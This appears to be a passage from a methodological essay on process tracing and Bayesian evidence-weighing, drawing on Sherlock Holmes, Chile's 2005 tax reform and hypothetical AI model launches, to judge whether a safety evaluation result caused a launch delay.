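Simpson had a potential murder weapon, so the hypothesis that he killed Straker passes a hoop test. Passing keeps him a suspect but does little to show that he is guilty. He also looks timid. If a timid man could never strike such a savage blow, the hypothesis fails a second hoop test and Simpson is innocent. If a timid man is merely unlikely to strike one, Simpson's appearance is only weak, straw-in-the-wind evidence in his favour.

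The curry is a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in Straker's own household, because only someone there could have chosen a dish that would hide the taste of the opium. The story's most famous clue, the dog that did nothing in the night, is a straw in the wind. It suggests that the dog knew whoever took the horse, which fits Straker but doesn't prove that he did it. The bill for expensive women's clothing found in Straker's pocket, which his wife knew nothing about, is another straw in the wind. It hints that he had money trouble, which would give him a motive for making the horse lose.

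Holmes concludes that Straker took the horse out at night to injure it with a surgical knife, and that it kicked him. In Collier's reading, Holmes rules out Simpson because of the curry, and suicide because nobody could shatter his own head that way. The straw-in-the-wind clues then suggest that the horse killed Straker. No single clue establishes Holmes's conclusion, but together they are as conclusive as a doubly decisive test.

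The elimination of Simpson is the weak point. The curry shows that he didn't arrange the drugging, but that clears him of the killing only if whoever drugged the boy also killed Straker. In the story, Straker drugged the boy and the horse killed Straker. Elimination also requires a complete list of suspects, and few investigators would have included the horse. Likewise, someone who rules out a server shortage and a competitor's launch has not shown that testing delayed a model, because officials may have asked for the delay.

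### A hoop test for a launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 2 March. On 20 February its testers report that the model can build working attacks on common software, and the company launches on 13 April instead. The hypothesis is that the report was decisive in the delay.

One hoop test is whether the result reached the people who chose the new date before they chose it. If the executives had already chosen the new date, 13 April, on 18 February, the report came too late to influence them, and the hypothesis fails. If they read the report on 20 February and chose the date three days later, the hypothesis survives, but so do rival explanations, because the executives presumably also read about servers and competitors that week.

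Mahoney (2012) argues in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that passing a hoop test supports a claim more when the required condition is rarer, because the test is then harder to pass. Methodologists used to say that passing adds little support. Mahoney takes an example from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who held that women had relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, Kerala's women should have had relatively high rates of literacy and survival. They did, and because this was unusual in India and in other very poor places, passing the test gave the claim real support. The test would have been trivial if the rates had been high everywhere.

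The hoop test of whether the result arrived in time is very easy to pass at a company that automatically emails every test report to every executive. It is much harder to pass at a company where test results normally stop two levels below the chief executive. If the chief executive there had the result before changing the date, something unusual happened, and it becomes more plausible that the result mattered. Mahoney thinks that passing several hard hoop tests can come close to smoking-gun support.

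### A smoking gun for a launch

Suppose the investigator finds a memo dated 23 February in which the head of product moves the launch to 13 April and gives the attack result as the reason. A company that had moved the date only because of late servers would be unlikely to produce such a memo. Failing to find one would show much less, because the executives might have agreed on the change by phone.

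How much the absence of confirming evidence counts against a hypothesis depends on how common such evidence is. Mahoney's example is the claim that people in Kerala consumed few calories. There was no good calorie data, but a high rate of severe undernutrition would have confirmed the claim. High rates were common in the rest of India, so Kerala's comparatively low rate counted heavily against it. Similarly, if a company's archive holds a memo explaining each of its last thirty schedule changes, and no memo cites a test result as a reason for the change in question, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis. A missing memo is only weak evidence at a start-up that settles most things in conversation.

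Passing a test can also provide stronger or weaker evidence. Bennett and Checkel's book gives the example of a smoking gun in the hand of the accused, which is less damning if the murder happened at a shooting range. The memo would likewise be less damning if the company's standard form for postponing a launch had a box for safety findings that staff filled in every time.

A smoking gun can be a feature of the outcome as well as a document. Wang argues that causes leave traces in the features of their outcomes, even when different causes lead to the same general type of outcome. Suppose the model that launches on 13 April has a new filter that blocks exactly the attacks in the testers' report. A late shipment of servers would not explain the filter. The filter is strong evidence that the evaluation result changed the product, but weaker evidence that it changed the launch date, because staff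 may have built the filter while they waited for servers.

### A straw for a launch

A public statement that safety comes first is straw-in-the-wind evidence. A company that postponed a launch because of a test result would probably issue one, but a company that was short of servers might do so almost as readily, because it sounds better than admitting to poor planning. A company that did act on the result might also keep quiet to avoid advertising a flaw.

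A false hypothesis may pass one straw-in-the-wind test by luck, Mahoney notes, but it is unlikely to pass many. This reasoning works only if the tests are reasonably independent. If five executives repeat a sentence from the press office, their statements count as one piece of evidence. Bennett and Checkel compare the problem to identifying a duck. A thousand quacks are no more convincing than a few, so it is better to check how the animal walks and flies. Similarly, after two or three public statements, an investigator will learn more from the release calendar than from a fourth statement.

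### Why a doubly decisive trace is rare

A doubly decisive trace would have to turn up almost whenever a result was decisive, and almost never otherwise. These requirements usually conflict, because adding detail to a prediction tends to make it more unique but less certain. If a result was decisive, the executives must have known about it, but they would often have known about it anyway. A memo that gives the old date, the new date and the test result as the reason for the change is close to unique, but many companies that acted on a result would never write one.

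One can imagine an exception in which the board signs two launch plans before testing begins, one for a clean result and one for an alarming result, and gives both to an outside auditor. The testers report directly to the auditor, who puts the matching plan into effect, and nobody at the company can override it. The two plans and the auditor's log would show conclusively whether the result decided the launch, much as the bank's camera shows who robbed it. I know of no developer that has given up this much control. Written safety frameworks come closest, but they let leadership interpret the result and often choose the response.

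Collier, following Bennett, accepts that single tests of this kind are rare in social science and recommends combining weaker ones, as Holmes does. For a launch, this could mean finding the memo, then checking separately that the servers were ready, that no competitor had moved its date and that no official had called.

### Steps that nobody recorded

The most important step, such as a conversation between two executives, may have left no record. Mahoney suggests looking for auxiliary traces, which are side effects that don't matter in themselves but show whether the step took place.

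They can work as hoop tests. If the executives dropped the 2 March date on 23 February, somebody should soon have cancelled the launch event and told the customer-support team. If the event was still on the calendar on 1 March and support staff were preparing to work the next day, the executives probably hadn't dropped the date when they said.

An auxiliary trace can also be a smoking gun if it could hardly exist unless the step had happened. Mahoney's example is the hundreds of thousands of records about Abraham Lincoln, which only make sense if he existed. In the launch case, such a trace might be an engineer's work ticket from 24 February asking for a filter "as agreed by the executives yesterday". The ticket would be good evidence that the executives discussed the problem on 23 February, but not that the discussion changed the launch date.

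Collier's Holmes example also includes an auxiliary trace. Some sheep near the stable had gone lame, and Holmes infers that Straker had practised on them before trying to injure the horse. The sheep played no part in Straker's death, but their lameness fits Holmes's account of Straker's plan. Collier counts this as straw-in-the-wind evidence, as he thinks auxiliary traces usually are.

After establishing the steps, the investigator has to connect them. An evaluation was decisive if its result was necessary for the decision, and Mahoney gives two tests for necessary causes.

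To confirm that the result was necessary, the investigator looks for an intermediate step that was itself necessary for the delay, and then asks whether that step needed the result. Barrington Moore used this reasoning to argue that England would not have become a democracy without the enclosure of common land, because democracy required the disappearance of the traditional peasantry, which in England required the enclosures. For the launch, suppose the company can't postpone anything without a vote of its safety committee, and the committee would not have voted for a delay without the attack result. Then there would have been no delay without the result. This argument assumes that the vote would still have been required if there had been no attack result. It fails if executives could have postponed for lack of servers without asking the committee.

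To refute the claim, the investigator looks for a step that was enough by itself to cause the delay and would have happened without the result. Suppose that on 16 February the head of operations had irrevocably promised the model's servers to another product until 13 April. That promise guaranteed the delay and did not depend on the testers' report of 20 February. The result was therefore not necessary for the delay, even if a sincere memo of 23 February gives the result as the reason.

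### Unique evidence and contradictory evidence

According to Collier's table, passing a doubly decisive test eliminates the rival hypotheses. Rohlfing (2014), in *Comparative Hypothesis Testing Via Process Tracing*, objects that evidence may be unique to a hypothesis, in that no rival predicts it, without contradicting any of the rivals.

Rohlfing's example is Daniel Ziblatt's study of electoral fraud in nineteenth-century Germany. Landowners could rig an election by taking over the local administration or by threatening people who depended on them. A landowner in charge of the district office is evidence of a takeover but not of threats. Landowners could have done both, so proof of a takeover does not rule out threats. When hypotheses exclude each other, evidence for one counts against the other. In trade talks, a government may accept any deal that leaves it better off, or it may care about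 gaining more than its partners. If it accepted a deal knowing that others would gain more, that supports the first hypothesis and weakens the second.

Rohlfing therefore adds a third dimension, mutual exclusiveness, to certainty and uniqueness. When a hypothesis passes a test, an investigator can reject a rival on that basis only if the two hypotheses make predictions that can't both be true. Otherwise the investigator has to test the rival separately. Mahoney had made part of this point in a note, observing that a doubly decisive test is really a separate test for each explanation, even if the same piece of evidence is used in all of them.

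The objection limits what the memo of 23 February can prove. A genuine memo contradicts the rival explanation that late servers alone caused the delay. It does not contradict the rival explanation that late servers would have caused the same delay after a clean result, because the memo and the shortage could both be real. If either explanation is true, the evaluation was not decisive. The memo is therefore a smoking gun for the claim that the result contributed to the decision, but weaker evidence for the claim that it was decisive. To test the second claim, the investigator needs evidence about the servers, such as an inventory showing that enough of them were ready on 2 March.

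Rohlfing also distinguishes evidence that is unique in principle from evidence that is unique in the case at hand. Researchers who can choose their cases can pick a company with idle servers, where a server shortage could not have caused a delay. Someone who has to explain a particular launch can't choose the case, but may be able to isolate part of the outcome, such as any weeks of delay after the missing servers arrived.

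### Doubtful generalisations and staged traces

Every test relies on a general claim that connects the trace to the hypothesis. Mahoney warns that if we have good reason to doubt this claim, a hoop test or smoking-gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. He recommends studying events that are close together in time, because the generalisations that connect them are often little more than truisms. It is safer to assume that staff ordered to stop a launch will stop it than to assume that a worrying result in January will affect a launch in June.

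Even the hoop test about timing relies on a claim that may be false. A result can't influence a decision that people have already made, but they may have heard about the result before the formal report. A tester might have warned an executive over lunch on 17 February. The decision also may not have been final. Executives who fixed the 2 March date in January might have been willing to cancel until the night before, so a clean result in late February could still have been decisive. The test should therefore use the last moment the company could have changed its plan. If the investigator doesn't know when that was, a result that seems to have come too late is only straw-in-the-wind evidence against the hypothesis.

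Van Evera describes two similar disputes among historians. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II held a warlike meeting with his military leaders, which some historians treated as a smoking gun for a German plot to start a major war. Critics replied that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean. If they are right, such talk was too common to be strong evidence of a plot. An executive's late-night message that "we can't ship this" has the same weakness if the executive sends one before every launch.

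Van Evera's other dispute concerns the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some historians blame a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted the Philippines. Others point out that these leaders' diaries, private letters and official files never mention one. Defenders of the theory answer that good conspirators leave no records, which reduces the failed hoop test to a straw-in-the-wind test. This defence is sometimes fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. An investigator studying a launch might accept it if the company's lawyers had told staff not to put safety worries in writing, but should otherwise be reluctant to.

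Concealment makes a failed test less damaging, but companies can also stage evidence, which makes a passed test less convincing. A company that expects outsiders to check whether executives saw the results can schedule a ten-minute briefing the day before sign-off. It will then pass the hoop test on timing whether or not the executives paid attention. Failing that test would still be as damaging as before, and arguably more so, because passing is so easy. The memo can be staged too. If a company would write one after any delay, whatever its cause, just to look responsible, the memo is hardly better evidence than the press release.

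Some political scientists go further and distrust all stated reasons. Collier (2011), in *Teaching Process Tracing*, quotes Nathaniel Beck's criticism of Nina Tannenwald, who argues that a moral taboo helped keep the United States from using nuclear weapons after 1945. Beck finds what policy-makers said about their decisions interesting, but argues that studying it is not the same as studying the causes. He has a point, because a leader who held back for fear of retaliation might prefer to talk about principle.

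But Tannenwald also found officials who wanted the option of using nuclear weapons and complained that the taboo restricted them. They would have had little reason to complain about a constraint that didn't exist. The equivalent for a launch would be a product manager who complains to a colleague on 24 February that the team has lost its launch date because of the hacking result. The manager gains nothing by crediting the testers, and a company that wanted to stage evidence of its own caution would be unlikely to think of faking such a complaint.

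## Weighing the traces with Bayes' rule

An investigator may find a memo that blames a launch delay on a test result, and a delivery note that suggests a server shortage instead, because it shows that new servers arrived in the week of the launch. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to combine the two pieces of evidence and judge which explanation is more probable overall, which can't be settled by calling one a smoking gun and the other a straw in the wind.

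For two competing hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence, E, the rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given". The prior odds are how many times more probable H₁ seemed than H₂ before the investigator saw the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

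*Integrated Inferences*, by Humphreys and Jacobs, gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a hundred and a test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. The prior odds of being sick are 1 to 99. A positive result is 99 times as probable for a sick person as for a healthy one, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1, and someone who tests positive has only a 50% chance of being sick. People tend to guess 99% because they confuse the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. The same mistake is easy to make about launches. Even if 90% of companies that delay a model because of a test result issue a statement about safety, it doesn't follow that 90% of companies issuing such statements delayed because of a test result.

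### The four tests as probabilities

Each of Van Evera's tests corresponds to two probabilities: that of finding the trace if the hypothesis is true, and that of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The numbers below are invented.

| Test | Chance of the trace if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
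| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

The last column uses the chances of not finding the trace. For the hoop test, these are 0.05 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false, a ratio of 0.1. An investigator's confidence in the hypothesis would therefore fall from 50% to about 9% after a failed hoop test, but rise to only 66% after a passed one. Finding the smoking gun would raise it from 50% to 94%, while failing to find it would lower it to 42%.

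With realistic probabilities, a failed hoop test doesn't quite eliminate a hypothesis. Its effect also depends on the prior. Someone who was 95% sure of the hypothesis would still be 66% sure after it failed this test. Humphreys and Jacobs point out that contrary evidence is quite likely to be a false alarm when we have very good reason to believe a hypothesis. They treat the four tests as regions of a continuous space, with many clues falling between them.

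### A five-week delay

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider the named tests unnecessary and propose estimating the probabilities directly. The researcher lists hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and gives each a prior probability. The researcher then identifies the evidence, estimates how probable each piece would be under each hypothesis, and applies Bayes' rule.

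Imagine a company that planned to launch a model on 4 May and launched it on 8 June. In late April its testers had reported that the model could break into common software. The investigator considers three explanations:

- **Test result.** The company would have launched on 4 May if the result had been clean.
- **Server shortage.** The company had too few servers, and would have postponed for that reason whatever the testers found.
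- **Commercial timing.** The company had enough servers, but would have postponed to get a better sales date whatever the testers found.

The evaluation was decisive only if the first explanation is true. The investigator knows that the company has been short of servers all year, and gives the explanations prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Fairfield and Charman advise the researcher to estimate how probable a trace is by imagining a world where the hypothesis is true and asking how surprising the trace would be there. The investigator has three traces.

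The first trace is a memo dated the day the company moved the launch, which gives the test result as the reason. Even if the result was the reason, the executives might have settled the matter by phone, so the investigator puts the chance of such a memo at 0.4. If either rival explanation is right, someone might still have written the memo to make the company look responsible, but this seems unlikely, so the investigator puts the chance at 0.05.

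The second trace is that the company launched in the week its new safeguards passed a retest. A company that was waiting for the safeguards would probably launch that soon, though it might take another week to prepare (0.6). If either rival explanation were true, staff might have built the safeguards while waiting for something else, and the timing would be a coincidence (0.15 and 0.1).

The third trace is that new servers arrived in that same week. The probability of this is 0.6 if the company was waiting for them. Otherwise the timing is a coincidence, with a probability of 0.2, because the company gets a delivery about every five weeks.

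| | Test result | Server shortage | Commercial timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance of the memo | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a launch in the week of the retest | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Chance of servers arriving that week | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All four multiplied | 0.0096 | 0.00225 | 0.0003 |
| Posterior probability | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The products in the fifth row add up to 0.01215, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior probabilities. The memo alone raises the probability of the test-result explanation from 20% to 67%. The retest raises it to 90%, and the arrival of the servers lowers it to 79%.

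### Adding up decibels

Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, as engineers measure sound. The weight of a piece of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 2 is about 3, and a ratio of 1, which favours neither hypothesis, is zero. Evidence for the rival has a negative weight. The investigator can then add the weights instead of multiplying ratios. For the test result against the server shortage:

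| | Ratio | Decibels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior odds | 0.4 | −4.0 |
| Memo | 8 | +9.0 |
| Launch in the week of the retest | 4 | +6.0 |
| Servers arriving that week | 0.33 | −4.8 |
| **Posterior odds** | **4.3** | **6.3** |

The scale makes it easy to see that the servers cancel about half the effect of the memo. Fairfield and Charman also argue that people judge ratios better on a logarithmic scale, because hearing and other senses work roughly logarithmically. The statistician I. J. Good thought that one decibel, the step from even odds to about 5 to 4, was the smallest difference in belief anyone could reliably express.

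They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. Andrew Bennett had illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, which they calculate amount to only 6 decibels. The smoking gun in the table of tests would provide about 12. Thirty decibels is a very demanding standard for a single internal company document, because the chance of finding a misleading memo would have to be a thousand times smaller than the chance of finding an honest one.

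### Starting from different priors

The three traces together favour the test result over the shortage by a likelihood ratio of 10.7, or about 10.3 decibels. The priors don't affect this ratio, but they do affect the conclusion.

| Priors (test, servers, timing) | Posteriors (test, servers, timing) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 |
| Equal thirds | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| 0.05, 0.65, 0.3 | 0.43, 0.52, 0.05 |

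A reader who initially thought the shortage was more than about eleven times as likely as the test result to be the cause would still favour the shortage after weighing the evidence. Someone who knew that the company had never let a test delay a launch might reasonably start with those odds.

Fairfield and Charman offer several ways to handle such disagreement. The researcher can choose priors that reflect background knowledge, give every hypothesis the same prior, try several sets, or report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. Equal priors still depend on how the researcher divides up the rival hypotheses. For example, splitting "commercial timing" into a competitor's launch and a partner's contract lowers the prior for the test result from a third to a quarter, even though the researcher has learned nothing about the company.

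The opposite mistake is to lump rival explanations together when assigning priors. Bennett considered three explanations for why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945 and found them about equally plausible at first glance, but gave the moral taboo a prior of 40% and the other two a combined 60%. Fairfield and Charman reply that if the three were equally plausible, each should have had a prior of one third.

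Lumping the rivals together also makes the likelihoods hard to estimate. They give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the scene of the crime. The glove is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. It is therefore hard to say how probable the glove is if we assume only that the first suspect is "not guilty". Humphreys and Jacobs argue that researchers need not always list the rivals, since "guilty" and "not guilty" already cover every possibility and researchers may be able to estimate from past data how often the clue turns up when the hypothesis is false. That seems right in principle, but few investigators will have such data for memos about launches, so listing the rivals is usually better.

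### When one trace makes another less surprising

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the traces already counted. The probability of two traces together is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

Suppose the chief executive says in an interview that the company delayed the model because of the test. The investigator puts the chance of the chief executive saying this at 0.7 if it is true and 0.35 if the real reason was servers, which gives a ratio of 2. A week later the chief executive repeats the claim on a podcast. Someone who has made a claim publicly will very probably repeat it whether or not it is true, so the chance is about 0.9 either way and the second statement has a ratio of 1. If the investigator gave every statement a ratio of 2, ten of them would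 combine to a ratio of about 1,000, which is Fairfield and Charman's standard for decisive evidence, even though the ten together provide little more evidence than the first.

Two different sources can also depend on each other. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher a story in December that also appeared in a newspaper in May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it. A researcher who hears the story in the interview first should therefore be less surprised to find the article later. Two traces are dependent if learning of one should change the expectation of finding the other, regardless of which came first.

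One trace can make another more likely under some hypotheses but not others, and this may be true of the five-week delay. If the company was waiting for servers and somebody wrote a misleading memo about the test, the same person might have made sure that the launch followed the retest. Given the memo, the chance of a launch in the week of the retest might then be 0.3 instead of 0.15 under the server shortage, and 0.2 instead of 0.1 under commercial timing. The posterior probability that the test result caused the delay would fall from 79% to 65%.

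An investigator can also be unsure how a company uses its memos. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the company is candid, meaning that it writes a memo naming a test after half of the delays that a test caused, and never otherwise. There is a one-third chance that it is posturing, meaning that it writes such a memo after every delay. The investigator initially gives the test result a 50% chance of having caused this delay, then finds a memo. Posturing companies write more of these memos, so finding one lowers the chance that the company is candid from two-thirds to one-third. The test certainly caused the delay if the company is candid, and has a 50% chance of having caused it if the company is posturing, so the overall chance is now 67%. An investigator who kept the original two-thirds chance of candor would get 83% instead. Humphreys and Jacobs warn against this error of updating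 one belief while holding a related one fixed.

### Which traces to look for

Investigators have limited time and access, so they must choose which traces to pursue. Humphreys and Jacobs choose traces by how well each one separates the causal types still possible.

In their example, an authoritarian regime collapses after an economic crisis. If a crisis brings down a regime by leaving it unable to pay its supporters, those payments are more likely to fall soon after the crisis when the crisis caused the collapse than when the regime would have fallen anyway.

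They also show how to derive such probabilities from a model of the process, instead of guessing each one separately. Their numbers can be applied to a launch. Suppose an alarming result leads the safety committee to ask for a delay half of the time, and a clean one never does. A request always delays the launch, but half of launches would slip without one. After an alarming result and a delay, three equally probable possibilities remain:

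- The committee asked, and the launch would otherwise have gone ahead on time.
- The committee asked, but the launch would have slipped anyway.
- The committee didn't ask, and the launch slipped for another reason.

The result made the difference only in the first, so the chance that it was decisive is one in three. That chance rises to one in two if we learn that the committee asked for a delay, and falls to zero if we learn that it didn't. Under these assumptions, the committee's request is a hoop test. Even a complete record of the steps from the result to the delay wouldn't settle whether the result was decisive, because it doesn't show whether the launch would have been delayed anyway.

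A trace's likelihood ratio is a poor guide to whether the trace is worth looking for, because the investigator may not find it. Humphreys and Jacobs compare two traces, each 99 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The first turns up 99% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. For the second, the figures are 9.9% and 0.1%. If the investigator starts from even odds, searching for the first should remove more than 95% of the uncertainty on average, measured as variance, while searching for the second should remove about 5%.

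The same calculation can compare the hoop test and the smoking gun from the table of tests. Which test is better depends on how probable the hypothesis already seems.

| Prior probability of the hypothesis | Uncertainty the hoop test should remove | Uncertainty the smoking gun should remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 13% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 80% | 27% | 7% |

Someone who doubts that a test result caused a delay should therefore look for the memo, while someone who already believes it would do better to check whether the result arrived in time, because learning that it came too late would change their conclusion most.

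### A real case: Chile's tax reform of 2005

In an appendix to their article, Fairfield and Charman apply their method to one of Fairfield's own case studies. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy for shareholders who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition, which had a majority in the senate, had resisted this for years. During that year's presidential campaign, the right's candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed the government for inequality, and President Ricardo Lagos publicly challenged the right to prove its concern by abolishing the subsidy. The opposition then voted to abolish it. Fairfield argues that the challenge made it too politically damaging for the right to refuse during an election.

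They compare this with three rival explanations. Chile's stable institutions may have encouraged the parties to cooperate. The right may have followed the material interests of the median voter. Or the right's wealthy supporters may have had less reason to defend the subsidy, because fewer shares were still eligible. The table shows, in decibels, how strongly each piece of evidence favours Fairfield's explanation over each rival.

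| Evidence | Institutions | Median voter | Weaker interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier governments dropped the idea because the right resisted | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Government sources credited the president's challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A finance ministry source described failed talks with business a few years before | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 0 | 30 |
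| A right-leaning newspaper reported that Lavín's advisers saw a trap | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| A deputy on the right said the party gave way to protect its candidate | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| **Total** | **156** | **115** | **133** |

The adviser's remark is strong evidence against two of the rival explanations but no evidence against the third, because legislators who follow the median voter would also fear losing votes.

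The deputy's admission was embarrassing, so Fairfield and Charman give it only a 5% chance even if Fairfield's explanation is right. It is still strong evidence, because they consider it about a thousand times less probable under each rival explanation. The government's own statements are the weakest evidence. Officials had reason to credit the president's cleverness whether or not it had mattered, and because they had probably discussed the reform with one another, Fairfield and Charman count two of their statements as a single piece of evidence. Fairfield had earlier used the named tests and treated these statements as strong support, and the previous failures to pass the reform as only weak support. For an AI launch, a product manager's complaint about a lost launch date would, like the deputy's admission, be stronger evidence than the company's praise for its own caution, which resembles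 the Chilean government's account.

Fairfield and Charman then test how robust the result is. A sceptic who initially gave Fairfield's explanation a probability of 0.0003% would end up almost certain of it. Even with most of the likelihood ratios divided by 50, a sceptic would need prior odds of about 10,000 to 1 against the explanation to end up undecided between it and the leading rival.

Another check went less well. The order in which a researcher considers the evidence should not affect the conclusion, so the two researchers repeated their analysis of the same six pieces of evidence in a different order. On the first attempt, the combined probability of the evidence under some hypotheses differed between the two orderings by several orders of magnitude, or tens of decibels. The researchers then adjusted both sets of numbers until they roughly agreed, so the final agreement is not an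 independent check.

The totals should not be taken literally. A weight of 115 decibels is a ratio of about 300 billion to one, and the chance that all four explanations are wrong must be far greater than one in 300 billion. But Fairfield's explanation leads by so much that it would probably still lead after correcting for errors of this size. Few launches are likely to have evidence that favors one explanation so strongly.

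### Zaks's objections and the reply

Sherry Zaks, the political scientist whose four relations between rival explanations appeared earlier, questions whether the Bayesian approach delivers what its supporters promise (*Updating Bayesian(s)*, 2021). One objection again concerns explanations that can both be true, such as greed and grievance as motives for joining a rebellion.

Bennett and colleagues' usual answer is to reword the hypotheses so that only one can be true. For example, the hypotheses could be that greed is the main motive, that grievance is the main motive, that each adds independently to the chance of rebellion, or that greedy leaders need aggrieved followers, so that neither motive is enough alone.

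The reply is logically sound, but it makes the estimates harder. For the five-week delay, an investigator might also want to distinguish a company that postponed only because it faced both the result and the shortage from one that would have postponed for either alone. The investigator would struggle to estimate how much more probable the memo would be at one than at the other. Fairfield and Charman concede that more complex hypotheses make it harder to assign numbers.

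Zaks also worries that comparing every pair of explanations would take too many calculations. Five explanations make ten pairs. Bennett and colleagues show that the researcher needs only four ratios for each trace, comparing one explanation with each of the others, and can calculate the rest from those. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, compares this to weighing a watermelon and a cantaloupe separately against peanuts, which also tells you how the two melons' weights compare.

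They recommend that a researcher who thinks of a new explanation halfway through go back to the original priors and weigh all the evidence again with that explanation included. An investigator who learns in August that officials had asked for the delay would therefore need to ask how probable the memo, the retest and the servers would be if that request had caused it.

The objection that the numbers are arbitrary is harder to answer. In *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, Zaks (2022) applies the method to a simple murder case with two suspects, in which a witness saw one suspect's car near the scene. Zaks has to estimate how probable this sighting would be if the other suspect had acted alone, which depends mostly on how often the first suspect drives through the neighbourhood. Zaks chooses one in ten for convenience. An investigator has no better basis for saying that a company short of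 servers would write a misleading memo one time in twenty.

Fairfield and Charman largely accept this. They know of no clear procedure for turning an interview into a probability, and they warn that numbers may make vague judgements look more precise than they are. The best defence of using numbers is that researchers who use only words make the same judgements without revealing them. Alan Jacobs, writing in the same symposium as Bennett, wants researchers to go further and derive their probabilities from an explicit model, as in the example of the safety committee. The model may be just as subjective, but readers can see its assumptions, and it keeps the probabilities consistent with one another.

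Zaks and the Bayesians also disagree about whether the benefits justify the effort. The appendix on Chile is longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. Fairfield and Charman report that a day or two of intensive workshops is not enough to teach the method, and that students' reasoning may get worse before it gets better. Bennett replies that, to his knowledge, nobody has proposed writing up every piece of evidence this way. He expects most researchers to use the logic informally or do calculations only for a few important pieces of evidence.

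### When numbers help

Fairfield and Charman expect little benefit from numbers when the evidence all points strongly the same way. If a memo names the test result, a product manager complains about it, and the company had idle servers and no competing launch, an investigator can explain in words why the result probably caused the delay. Numbers also help little when all the evidence is weak. If an investigator has only press statements, a calculation will mostly return the priors.

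The case for calculating is stronger when the evidence is mixed, as it often is for launches. Jacobs considers the formal method ideally suited to such cases, because people who weigh evidence only in words have no principled way to weigh a few strong traces against many weak ones. Fairfield and Charman are more cautious, because small changes in the estimates can reverse the conclusion when the evidence is mixed.

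The five-week delay supports their caution. If the company would write a memo naming the test after one in five of the delays the test didn't cause, rather than one in twenty, the posterior probability that the test result caused this delay drops from 79% to 48%, almost level with the server shortage at 45%. Publishing the 79% as a finding would therefore be misleading. The calculation is still useful because it shows that much of a disagreement about this launch may be about how readily the company blames a test. People on either side can check this in the company's memos from earlier delays, especially delays when it was plainly waiting for servers.

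## Traces in the order and timing of events

A chronology of a launch is often the easiest evidence to use, because it can rule out an explanation without anyone having to judge the executives' motives. An investigator needs at least six dates to build one.

| Event | Where to look for the date | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First alarming result | Test logs, staff messages | The formal report may come days after the testers knew |
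| End of testing | System card, outside testers' reports | Some tests continue after the launch decision |
| Internal decision | Minutes, sign-off forms, changed schedules | A meeting may only confirm what executives had already agreed |
| Outside commitments | Contracts, event bookings | A contract may let the developer withdraw |
| Announcement | Company website | It may come long before or long after the decision |
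| Access | Release notes, download pages | Partners may get the model weeks before the public |

The investigator can often narrow an event down only to a few days. Recording the earliest and latest possible dates is then better than recording a single best guess.

### When the choice became costly to reverse

The date of a test result is best compared with the last moment the company could have changed its plan, which may come well after executives approve the launch. That moment depends partly on how serious the result is, because cancelling gets more expensive as the sales team briefs customers and partners build products around the model. A company might cancel on the morning of the launch if it learned that the model helps people make nerve agents, but not if it learned of a modest rise in deception.

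The announcement seldom falls on that date. Many companies announce a model on the day they open access, after they have made the expensive commitments. An announcement can also come long before that date. In March 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an open-weight model (one whose numerical parameters anyone can download), and the company then postponed it twice.

The developer of an open-weight model can reverse its decision to release only until it uploads the weights. In a statement quoted by Samaa TV, Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." A company that runs a model on its own servers can still add a filter or withdraw the model after launch. An evaluation result that arrives after such a launch can't have influenced the decision to launch, but it can determine whether the company keeps the model available.

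### The timing hoop and its exceptions

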